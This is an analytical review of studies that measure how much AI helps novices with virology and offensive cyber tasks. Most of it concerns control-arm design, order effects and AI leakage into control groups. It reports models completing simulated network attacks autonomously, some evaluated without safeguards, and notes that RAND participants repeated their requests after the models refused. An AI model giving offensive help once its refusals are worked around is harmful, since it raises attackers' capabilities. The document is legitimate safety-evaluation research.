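The design of the virology test also put the control arm at a disadvantage. SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review, editing and testing on non-experts. The removed questions included those that non-experts could answer with a web search, so a control arm of non-experts with a web search was almost bound to do badly on the rest.

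The filter made sense because SecureBio wanted to know whether models could supply practical knowledge that is hard to look up. But the uplift ratio from such a test applies to problems on which web search fails, and a novice's actual work would include many problems that a search can solve.

### When participants already have the key paper

Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which the model arm had no advantage. Participants had to work through a six-part protocol-design problem, and the researchers first gave them the published paper documenting the underlying method and up to two hours to study it. In every other task, participants had to find their own sources.

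Participants were given the paper, so they had to interpret it but did not have to search the literature. Zhang and colleagues say that this "likely compresses the potential uplift window". The control arm averaged 58.2%, and one control participant wrote that AI seemed less necessary here than in tasks that required a lot of information.

The explanation is plausible, and two other results support it. The science group gained a great deal from AI on coding tasks, so its members could evidently use the models well. When the researchers gave the same problem to models working alone, with web access but without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. A novice with AI would probably have found it too, whereas a novice with only a search engine might not. If so, withholding the paper would have lowered the control group's score more than the AI group's.

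Nobody tested this directly, though, because no group attempted the task without the paper. With only 15 participants, the sample may also have been too small to show an advantage.

Giving both arms the same paper is fairer than giving papers only to the model arm, as Meta did, but it tests only what AI adds for someone who already has the right source. If AI helps mainly by finding that source, the comparison leaves out its main benefit. Scale AI writes in its summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer and more complex tasks, but this task was the longest and showed no gap in AI's favour.

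### Questions that people could find online

A few participants found that some questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench were available in full online. The researchers stopped collecting responses for Humanity's Last Exam early and collected more for the other benchmarks. They kept LAB-Bench, where people could find very few of the questions, and asked participants not to look at the answers.

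Published benchmark questions could raise or lower the measured uplift. If control participants found answers, their scores would rise and the uplift would shrink. But participants in the model arm could search as well, and the models may have seen the questions during training, which would increase the uplift. This is less of a concern for three of the other benchmarks, World Class Biology and the molecular biology and pathogen tests, which SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes as non-public.

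### Experts without AI or colleagues

For four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues had a second reference group of biology experts working without AI. Novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of them, including the virology test (novices averaged 27.7%, experts 22.2%) and the pathogen test (41.3% and 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

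The two sides worked under different rules.

| | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | Up to 90 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes |
| AI models | Several, plus Deep Research | Banned |
| Internet | Allowed | Allowed |
| Help from colleagues | No rule reported | Banned |
| Questions on the virology and pathogen tests | A general selection | Matched to each expert's specialties |

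Matching the questions to specialties favoured the experts. For the virology test, SecureBio recruited people with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. About three dozen of them answered sets of questions in areas they had named as their specialties. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the expert score for the pathogen test also comes from tailored sets rather than the whole test.

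The other differences favoured the novices. They had three to six times as long for each question. The model arm's pathogen test scores rose as people kept working, so some of the ten-point lead on that test may come from the extra time. A fairer comparison would use the novices' answers after 30 minutes, which the researchers collected.

The ban on colleagues probably matters more. In SecureBio's account, a virologist describes troubleshooting during a doctorate as showing results to several colleagues with experience of the technique. The virologist explains the low expert scores in a similar way, since each correct answer is the agreed view of a few virologists and one person working alone often misses it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, teams of top virologists perform about as well as the latest models, which score 55% to 61%. That is more than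 twice the average for individual experts and about twice the score of novices with AI.

Banning the experts from using AI was fairly realistic. SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. But as experts take up AI, the comparison will become a poorer measure of how far ahead of novices they are. A group of experts with AI would have shown whether training still gives people an advantage when everyone has the same models.

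The results support the claim that, on written troubleshooting questions, a novice with AI and plenty of time can do as well as a specialist who works alone, quickly and without AI. They don't show that AI makes a novice as capable as a working virology laboratory.

### Models that did better alone

Novices with AI often scored lower than the models did by themselves.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Average model alone | Best model alone |
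|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% | — |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | — | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | — | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% | 21.1% |

Comparing participants with the best model is a demanding test, because they couldn't know in advance which model would do best. About half of those in the model arm said they were unsure which model's answer to trust. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and suggest that some participants relied on them too little.

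On Humanity's Last Exam, people with AI beat even the best model alone. The researchers take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on less structured questions. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark had only 18 questions and people had found some of them online.

The models' lead does not seem to come from web access. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that top models without tools beat the expert scores on the virology test's text questions and on one part of LAB-Bench.

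The gap between the control arm and the model arm is a poor measure of what a model can do. On the virology test, o3 alone scored 43.8%, according to SecureBio. A novice who copied its answers would have gained about 39 percentage points over the control arm, but the model arm gained only 23. These figures are only roughly comparable, because o3 answered the whole test, while the novices answered 60 questions with a mixture of models. Still, they suggest that novices got a little under three-fifths of the gain they could have had by copying o3.

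The gap could also exaggerate how much AI would help a novice with a problem of their own. Here each problem came as a finished question, often with the possible answers listed. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio describes a typical virology question as one that gives the virus, the cells, the conditions and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. Someone working in a laboratory has to notice those details and decide which ones matter. Participants with AI could paste in the question, and about 80% of them asked for a direct answer at least once. One wrote that they were finding answers more than learning the principles behind them.

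This may partly explain why Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift in laboratory work with models from the same period. *From Protocol to Pipette* attributes the contrast mainly to physical skill, which AI teaches less well than knowledge. A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND suggests that the models also contributed. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, transcripts from the laboratory trial showed that models frequently gave incorrect advice. On screen, people with AI also missed 72% of the virology questions, and they often failed to notice their mistakes. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control arm.

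## Control conditions in cyber studies

Hacking happens entirely on a computer, so a cyber study can have participants attack a practice machine with deliberate weaknesses instead of asking them for a written plan. Scoring is also simpler than in biology, because a participant either gains control of the machine or does not. Even so, few organisations have published controlled studies of people attempting offensive cyber tasks. Meta ran one in 2024, and RAND ran a larger trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025 and early 2026. Most other cyber evaluations test the model alone.

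### Meta's two hours

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* only summarizes Meta's hacking study, which Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe in full in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. The participants were 62 Meta employees, 31 of them with experience in offensive security. Meta called the other 31 novices, but it accepted only people who were familiar with the Linux command line, so they knew far more than ordinary beginners.

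Participants worked for one hour with a search engine and no language model, then, after a break of five to ten minutes, for another hour with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. They attacked a different target each hour, both easy practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box. Meta divided the task into four phases, from surveying the target to gaining full control of it. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead corrected their reports using records of what they had typed.

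| Change in the hour with Llama 3 | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
| p-value for the rate of completing phases | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 in each hour. The uplift ratio was 1.22, and the absolute gain was less than 6 percentage points. Meta counted completed phases, which captured partial progress. No novice completed all four phases in either hour, so counting only full control of the machine would have given a score of zero for both hours.

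The time savings are harder to interpret because they cover only people who reached the same phase in both hours. Wan and colleagues add that the phases novices may have finished faster would not have taken them long anyway.

The statistical analysis may also have missed a real effect. Meta used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach an event. In its standard form, the test treats the two sets of times as coming from different people. The same people worked in both hours of Meta's study, and Wan and colleagues do not mention adjusting the test for this. Without an adjustment, Meta would have lost much of the benefit of a within-subjects design. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects.

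Participants' impressions were more favourable than the results. Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but these impressions were almost unrelated to whether a person had worked faster with it.

### What a fixed order does

Meta's participants always worked without Llama 3 in the first hour and with it in the second, so the comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of going second. By the second hour, participants were used to the equipment and may have learned useful techniques, both of which would make the model look more helpful than it was.

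Other effects of going second would make the second condition look worse. Participants may have been tired, or felt rushed if a session ran late and clashed with a meeting. One participant also reported waiting for the model to finish long answers in case the observers wanted the complete output, but this came from being watched and would have happened in either hour.

Meta accounted for possible differences in difficulty between the two practice machines, a common problem, by randomly assigning half of each group to start with one machine and half with the other. If one machine was easier, it was the target about equally often with and without the model, so the difference should largely cancel out. This does not control for practice or fatigue, because participants always used the model second.

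Practice alone can look like uplift. Suppose the model is useless, but people complete an average of 1.0 phases in their first hour and 1.3 in their second because of practice. With Meta's fixed order, the model would appear to add 0.3 phases. If a random half of the participants used the model first, the averages with and without it would both be (1.0 + 1.3) ÷ 2 = 1.15, so there would be no apparent uplift.

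Now suppose the model really adds 0.2 phases and practice still adds 0.3.

| Group | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| Starts without the model | 1.0 without the model | 1.5 with the model |
| Starts with the model | 1.2 with the model | 1.3 without the model |

A study with only the first group would measure a gain of 0.5. With both groups, the average is (1.5 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 1.35 with the model and (1.0 + 1.3) ÷ 2 = 1.15 without it, which gives the correct gain of 0.2.

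Randomising the order fails if people learn something from the model and keep using it afterwards. If this carryover raised the second group's score in its unaided hour from 1.3 to 1.5, the measured gain would fall to 0.1. Researchers can check for carryover by comparing only the first hours, before anyone switches. That comparison gives 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, but it needs more participants because it compares different people.

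In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied two defensive cyber tasks and observed a learning effect when people moved from working with a model to working alone. They randomised the order of aided and unaided work for 34 people who sorted phishing emails from genuine ones. For 24 people who looked for intrusions in network data, they always put the unaided work first, saying that this would avoid fatigue during a demanding task. But a fixed order does not reduce the total work, and it means that any fatigue affects the part done with the model.

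A later defensive study, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), balanced the tasks in another way. Each participant repaired two pieces of vulnerable software with a model and two without, and every piece appeared in both conditions across participants. Participants had web access throughout.

In Meta's study, practice probably favoured the model, and a modest practice effect could account for the novices' entire gain of only seven phases among 31 people. This makes the lack of significant uplift for novices somewhat more convincing, unless fatigue and time pressure cancelled the benefit of practice. Wan and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the differences came from the model, chance or bias in the design.

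### The tools in Meta's control hour

Participants in the control hour had a search engine and a machine that Hack The Box supplies with ordinary hacking tools already installed. They used the same kind of machine in the hour with Llama 3. This was sensible, since a real attacker can download such tools for free. If the control hour had lacked them, the comparison would have measured the value of the tools as well as the model.

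Staff on a video call explained the goal, introduced the tools and stayed available to help. The paper does not report how much help they gave. Participants received the target's network address but not its name, so a published solution would have been harder to search for.

Wan and colleagues do not list the websites participants could visit. Participants could presumably use public databases of known software weaknesses, since the paper mentions no ban on them and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the first hour as having "access to the open internet". The rules prohibited language models in the first hour, but Wan and colleagues do not say whether participants had to turn off or ignore AI-generated answers in search results.

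Participants copied text between a chat window and their hacking machine because Llama 3 could not run commands itself. Wan and colleagues call the model "unmoderated", which suggests that Meta had switched off its separate safety filter. They do not report how often the model itself refused to help.

### RAND's randomised trial

RAND avoided order effects by assigning different people to each condition. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had access to leading AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. All attempted challenges that formed three complete attacks of differing difficulty.

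| | Meta | RAND for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 157 |
| Comparison | Same people, model always second | Different people, randomly assigned |
| Time | One hour in each condition | Eight hours |
| Control condition | Search engine and installed hacking tools, no language model | "Without AI access" |
| Model refusals | Not reported | Affected half of the model arm |
| Novices' result with AI | 22% more phases | 18 points more completions of the easiest attack |
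| More skilled participants' result with AI | 6% fewer phases | 5 points more completions of the easiest attack |

RAND generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing the attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so RAND could have detected only a very large effect on them, as with the hardest tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial.

The gain of 18 percentage points for novices on the easiest attack is large enough to matter, but it is uncertain. For example, if each arm had 40 novices, and 20% completed the attack without AI and 38% with it, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. That range includes both no benefit and a tripling of the success rate.

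Both trials found a better result for less experienced people, although neither provides strong evidence of a difference between the groups. In RAND's trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

The control arm's learning materials matter because, if novices mainly needed an introduction to the subject, a good tutorial might have given them much of the same help as AI. RAND's summary of the trial says that the control groups had no AI, but it does not specify which websites, tutorials or hacking tools they could use, or how RAND treated AI features in search engines. The 18-point gain could therefore be the benefit of AI over a rich set of free resources or over a much poorer one.

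Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and more technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

Refusals may also have reduced the measured uplift. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three further attempts. The trial therefore measured what people could do with models that still had safeguards, whereas Meta had removed at least some of its own safeguards.

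### Competitions between teams that chose AI

Hack The Box compared far more people than either trial did. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges over 72 hours. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Across all challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% of teams it was 1.69 times as high.

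Help Net Security calls this possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but the human-only teams were not a randomised control arm, because teams chose whether to enter with AI. Those able to set up an agent may already have been more skilled or more committed. A later Hack The Box competition suggests that this is a real problem. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, although only 54 teams in the whole competition did. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) quotes Hack The Box as saying that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better".

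Group size also distorts the comparison between the best teams. In the first competition, the best of 958 human-only teams solved all 36 challenges and the best of 120 AI teams solved 32. The best team will usually come from the larger group even if the two groups are equally good on average.

### Testing the model without a person

Most current cyber evaluations have no human participants. In Meta's later *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, four openly available models attempted ten Hack The Box machines on their own. None took full control of any machine, though they completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps on average. These results can be used to compare the models with each other, but not with the 2024 participants, who had different machines and a one-hour limit.

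AISI tests much stronger models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI had also noted about an earlier test that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts.

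Evaluators often relate such results to the time a human expert would need. AISI does this for a separate collection of shorter tasks. It timed experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI excludes its ranges from this calculation because it had only two.

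AISI's expert completion times are useful for ranking tasks by difficulty, but they do not replace a control arm. They show how long a task takes someone who can do it, not how many novices would succeed in a day with a search engine. Many novices might never succeed. AISI also acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower than those it timed, and that it has only a few human times for its six longest tasks.

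The comparison also depends on how much text the model is allowed to process. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a similar method with ten professional security experts. It found that GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When the researchers let the model process five times as much text, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, with the experts' times unchanged.

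Uplift depends on who is using the model, so even perfectly measured expert times can't determine it. If a model completes an attack in 6 of 10 attempts, it could raise the success rate of people who would otherwise always fail by up to 60 percentage points. Someone who already succeeds half the time would gain only 10 points by handing it the work, though someone who can correct the model's mistakes might gain more.

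A simple approximation shows when the missing control arm matters less:

**success with AI ≈ share of people who get the agent working × agent's success rate + share who do not × success rate without AI**

Suppose novices almost never succeed without AI, but 70% of them can set up an agent that always succeeds. About 70% will then complete the attack with AI, and nearly all of that is uplift. The main unknown is how many novices can get the agent working.

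*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), tested Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands itself, on the challenges from an earlier human trial. With models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process stalled.

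This follow-up is better evidence about uplift than a comparison with estimated times, because RAND had already watched people attempt the same challenges for eight hours and mostly fail. It strongly suggests that the earlier null result no longer holds for anyone who can operate such an agent. But no novices took part in the follow-up, so the claim in its title is an inference. RAND notes that some non-technical people may find the software daunting to install and run. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which made the attempt faster and cheaper.

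By December 2026, AISI had tested models on a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models had no safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

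The older model attempted the same network, so it serves as a baseline for what the new model adds. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although it said that a person steering the agent could improve the results. Skilled attackers already succeed at some of these tasks without AI, so the model's score alone is not enough to estimate how much it would help them.

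## How studies kept AI out of the control arm

If some participants in an internet-only control arm use a chatbot, the measured uplift shrinks because both arms have had help from AI. Taking AI away can instead inflate the measured uplift, because people who normally rely on AI may do worse without it than if they had never used it. Keeping AI out of the control arm became harder as it spread from chatbot websites into the search engines and ordinary sites that control participants could use.

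### What "internet only" had to exclude

In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI banned control participants from using ChatGPT, other companies' models and AI built into search engines. It gave Google's Bard and Search Generative Experience as examples of built-in AI.

By 2025, control participants had to take an extra step to avoid AI in an ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues, whose study was under way in May 2025, told their control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI Overview, a summary written by a language model. Researchers also had to exclude AI features on other websites. For Active Site's laboratory trial, which began in June 2025, Hong and colleagues list Reddit Answers, an AI feature of the discussion site Reddit, among the tools that were off limits. Control participants could still read Reddit's discussions.

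A ban on AI works best when participants have to seek it out. If an AI-generated summary appears above ordinary search results, a participant may read it before remembering the rule. Researchers must then either remove the summaries or trust participants to avoid reading them dozens of times a day.

AI-written text on ordinary websites is even harder to exclude. Someone can ask a chatbot a question and post the answer on a forum, where a control participant may later find it. A firewall that blocks chatbots lets this text through, and a proctor watching the screen may not recognise it. OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues do not describe a filter for such text or estimate how much of it their participants read. The text probably helps participants less than a chatbot would, because they cannot ask it follow-up questions or describe a failed experiment to it.

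Whether AI-written text on the web counts as leakage depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who want to know what a model adds to the current web should leave it in. Those who want to compare AI with no AI would prefer to remove it, but have no practical way of doing that. Two studies with identical rules, one in 2023 and one in 2025, would therefore have somewhat different controls.

The meaning of "AI" changes over time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues mentioned technology that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". A literal ban on AI might cover spelling correction and machine translation. OpenAI's ban on "generative AI" and Active Site's block on tools based on language models are clearer, and named examples make them clearer still.

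### Proctors, firewalls and trust

Three of the biological studies describe how they enforced their rules. OpenAI supervised its two groups differently, so the table lists them separately.

| | OpenAI, experts | OpenAI, students | Scale AI and SecureBio | Active Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in search | Banned | Banned | Avoided by using the "Web" tab | Blocked |
| Enforcement | Proctor watching screens in person, phones confiscated, threat of disqualification | Live proctored session, threat of disqualification | Log of model use on the study's own platform | Firewalls on study devices and the network, activity-tracking software |
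| Length of the work | Up to 5 hours | Up to 5 hours | Up to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| AI use in the control arm | Not reported | Not reported | No figure given | 4 of 76 people |

OpenAI supervised its experts the most strictly. They worked at a secure site without their phones, and a proctor watched their screens for violations. OpenAI introduced much of this security because some experts were using a version of GPT-4 without safeguards, but it also helped keep AI out of the control arm. A proctor can notice tools that are missing from a firewall's fixed blocklist.

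The students' sessions were also live and proctored, but OpenAI mentions watching screens in person only for the experts. The students may therefore have been supervised less closely, even though about half of them used language models every day. OpenAI also recorded participants' searches on external websites, which could have revealed some violations, but it does not report whether it disqualified anyone.

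Constant observation is practical only in a short study. Watching 25 control experts for up to five hours each takes at most 125 hours. Active Site's 76 control participants could each attend 156 hours of sessions, or almost 12,000 hours in total.

Active Site instead gave participants laptops and smartphones, and blocked all known AI tools on both the devices and the laboratory's network. Either block alone would have left a gap, because participants could have used a personal phone to get around a block on study laptops, or a mobile connection to get around a block on the network. Active Site also tracked which applications and websites participants used. The two arms worked in separate rooms or areas, so control participants could not easily see a model user's screen.

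The firewalls covered only the time participants spent in the laboratory. Sessions took up 156 hours, about a ninth of the eight weeks, and participants had their own devices the rest of the time. The bans on researching the tasks or using AI at home therefore depended on participants' honesty. The firewalls could also block only the tools researchers knew about.

Scale AI and SecureBio had the weakest enforcement of the three. Their platform recorded every call to the models it hosted, so the logs would have shown if a control participant opened the study's own chat tool. The logs did not cover ChatGPT use in another browser window, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The "Web" tab removed Google's AI summary but did not block chatbots or AI features elsewhere.

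The researchers mainly argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were in-person staff paid by the hour. They also gave each benchmark a code name to make cheating harder. It is reasonable to expect little deliberate cheating under these conditions, but they don't rule out people breaking the rules out of habit or by accident. The argument about staff also doesn't cover the 47 people with science backgrounds who did the coding and long virology tasks.

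The ten people who alternated between working with and without AI could also have carried over what they learned from it, which no firewall can prevent. This would have raised the control scores, so the large uplift in this study would, if anything, be an underestimate. Weak enforcement is more worrying in a study that finds no uplift, because leakage could have hidden a real effect.

It is unclear how several other studies dealt with chatbots, AI answers in search results, or both. These are RAND's planning study and cyber trial, Meta's two studies, Anthropic's planning trials and the UK AI Security Institute's protocol study. Of these, RAND's planning study left the most time for control participants to use AI, since its teams worked for seven weeks.

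### How leakage dilutes uplift

Suppose a share *c* of control participants secretly use AI and get the model's full benefit. The control arm is then a mixture of people performing at the control level and people performing at the model arm's level:

**observed control score = (1 − c) × true control score + c × model score**

Subtracting this from the model score gives:

**observed absolute gain = (1 − c) × true absolute gain**

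For example, suppose 15% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a fifth of the control arm uses AI, the control arm's success rate becomes 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%. The absolute gain falls from 15 percentage points to 12, and the uplift ratio from 2.0 to 1.67. The next table shows the results when other shares of the control arm use AI.

| Control participants who use AI | Observed control success | Absolute gain | Uplift ratio |
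|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15 points | 2.0 |
| 5% | 15.75% | 14.25 points | 1.90 |
| 20% | 18% | 12 points | 1.67 |
| 50% | 22.5% | 7.5 points | 1.33 |
| 100% | 30% | 0 points | 1.0 |

Leakage also makes a real effect harder to detect. The sample a study needs grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − c)², where c is the leakage rate, so a study with 20% leakage needs about 56% more participants to have the same chance of finding the effect.

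The ratio shrinks more when the true ratio is large. If *R* is the true ratio:

**observed ratio = R ÷ (1 + c × (R − 1))**

If one in five control participants used AI undetected, a true uplift ratio of 5 would appear as 5 ÷ 1.8 = 2.8. Anthropic used 5 and 2.8 as the two thresholds for its planning trials, so this much leakage could move a model from the upper threshold to the lower one.

One control participant secretly using AI could have noticeably changed the result of Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. The control group averaged 25% and the model group 63%, a ratio of 2.5. Suppose the control group had ten people and one of them secretly got the full benefit of the model and scored 63%. The other nine would have averaged about 21%, and the ratio without that person would be 3.0. Anthropic has not reported any such case, and a public chatbot would probably have helped less than Opus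 4 without safeguards. Still, researchers using a control group this small need to describe how they kept AI out of it.

When control participants get only part of the benefit of AI, *c* can be reduced in proportion. If 20% of them use a weaker model that provides half the gain, the dilution is the same as if 10% had received the full gain.

Leakage is a poor explanation for the gap between students and experts in OpenAI's study. GPT-4 raised students' accuracy by 0.25 points and experts' by 0.88. If leakage alone caused the difference, 1 − c in the formula would equal 0.25 ÷ 0.88, or 0.28, which means about 72% of the control students (18 of 25) used AI without being caught. That is implausible in proctored sessions, even if some students did break the rules.

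### The four participants in Active Site's trial

Active Site is the only one of these studies to report a figure for AI use in the control arm. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI for help with the study, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Hong and colleagues kept all four in the main analysis, then repeated it without them and reached the same conclusions.

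The dilution from the reported use would be largest if all four had received the models' full benefit. In that case, *c* is 4 ÷ 76, or 5.3%, and the observed gain would be 94.7% of the true gain. In cell culture, the task with the largest difference between the arms, the observed gain of 13.6 points would correspond to a true gain of 14.4, so leakage would have reduced the gain by 0.8 points. If using AI in a quarter of the sessions brought a quarter of the benefit, the reduction would be only about 0.2 points.

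Dilution cannot reverse the direction of an average effect either. On the core sequence of three tasks, model users did 1.4 points worse than control participants, and correcting for dilution widens that gap to 1.5 points.

This calculation describes averages, and only five control participants completed the core sequence. In the most extreme case, those five would have included all four control participants who used AI. Removing them would leave 1 success among 72 control participants, or 1.4%, compared with 5.2% in the model arm. Even that difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.20 on the trial's one-sided test). The check by Hong and colleagues is more useful than the formula for this outcome because it uses the four people's actual results.

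The upper bound also holds only if everyone who used AI admitted it. Some may not have, and an exit survey may miss people who left early. But for undisclosed use to hide half of the true gain in cell culture, 38 of the 76 control participants would have had to get the models' full benefit. Firewalls were in place during every session, so use on that scale is unlikely.

### Taking AI away from regular users

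People who use AI every day may search less skilfully without it, or give up sooner because they know a faster method exists. An internet-only control group of daily users could therefore score lower than a group of people who had never used AI. The measured uplift would then include both the benefit of the model and the disadvantage of losing a familiar tool.

In the earlier example, suppose withdrawal lowers control success from 15% to 12%. The absolute gain rises from 15 points to 18, and the ratio from 2.0 to 2.5. If a fifth of the control arm also uses AI secretly, the observed control rate is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 30% = 15.6%, which gives a gain of 14.4 points and a ratio of 1.9. The two errors nearly cancel here, but researchers cannot count on that.

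If control participants do worse because they are used to working with AI, that drop belongs in an estimate of how much worse today's users would do if they lost access to it. The same drop would be an error in an estimate of how much AI has improved on what novices could do before chatbots existed.

The evidence that losing access to AI affected these studies is weak. Active Site's data offer the best test, because Hong and colleagues asked participants about their previous experience with language models. If losing AI hurt experienced users, those in the control arm should have done worse than people with less experience. Instead, each standard deviation of additional experience was associated with 1.35 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% interval 0.84 to 2.17). The interval is consistent with a modest harmful effect, but not a large one.

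That result is limited because experienced AI users may also have been more capable or motivated, which could hide any drop in their performance from losing AI access. Cell culture also depends heavily on manual skill, so losing a chatbot may matter less there than in a writing or coding task.

Active Site trained everyone to use AI before random assignment, so half of the participants learned to use it and then had to work without it. Yet both arms reported similar frustration and effort on a standard workload questionnaire throughout the eight weeks, and the control participants did not appear to be demoralised.

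OpenAI's data do not show a withdrawal effect either. If losing a daily tool had badly hurt the control students, the gap between the student arms should have been large, but it was smaller than the gap between the expert arms. This evidence is weak because only the experts had a model without safeguards. OpenAI also found no effect of previous language model use on accuracy, but its samples were small and it does not report the result for the control arm alone.

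Taking AI away might have mattered more in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, where some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and the ten people doing the written tasks repeatedly switched between having AI and not having it. One control participant described web searches and software documentation as "completely ineffective" for a coding task. Another, working on the pathogen test, found the available resources too complex to understand.

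Those comments show that the tasks were hard without AI, but a novice who had never used a chatbot might have written the same things. After each task, Zhang and colleagues suggested that control participants write about obstacles a language model might have helped them overcome. Repeating that suggestion for two months could itself have lowered their confidence or effort.

However, an automated reading of participants' notes found more frustration when they had AI than when they did not, by an estimated 39 percentage points. Participants may still have been less motivated without AI, but the frustration result is not evidence of that.

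Researchers could test for withdrawal more directly by recruiting regular AI users and asking a random half to stop using AI for several weeks before the study. If those people then did better in the control arm than people who had stopped that morning, the difference would be an estimate of how much losing the tool lowers performance in the short term.

### What researchers suggest

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which control participants use a banned tool themselves, from spillover, in which AI's help reaches them indirectly, for example when a friend in the model arm shares a useful method. Both have occurred in other randomised trials, but the researchers judge the usual precautions inadequate for language models.

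One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, especially with an internet-only control. A patient who does not receive an experimental drug usually has no other way to get it, whereas a control participant can open a chatbot in seconds. Cheating and talk between participants are both bigger problems in longer and more realistic studies, which give people more opportunities for each.

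The interviewees proposed several remedies:

- Researchers can monitor control participants and remove those who break the rules.
- After the study, they can offer an amnesty, in which people admit to using AI without losing anything.
- They can separate the arms by scheduling them at different times or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet.
- They can provide restricted laptops and block AI sites on the network.
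- They can design payments that reward people for following the rules.

Active Site had already used several of these methods in its trial. The trial and the interview paper share two authors, including Hong, so the paper's recommendations are not fully independent support for the trial's design.

Removing control participants who used AI can create a new bias, because people may turn to AI when they are struggling. If researchers remove them from the control arm but keep equally weak people in the model arm, the control average rises and the uplift looks smaller. Hong and colleagues reported that their conclusions held with and without the four AI users.

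An amnesty lets researchers estimate *c*. They can then divide the observed gain by 1 − *c* to approximate the gain without leakage. In the example with 20% leakage, 12 ÷ 0.8 gives the true gain of 15 points. The correction's accuracy depends on whether participants report honestly and whether control participants who used the model got its full benefit.

Paskov and colleagues point out that people without strong incentives to perform well have less reason to cheat, which supports the argument by Zhang and colleagues. But a real attacker would be highly motivated, and paying participants for success to imitate that motivation also gives the control group a reason to use AI. Firewalls or close supervision are therefore more important in studies that pay for success.

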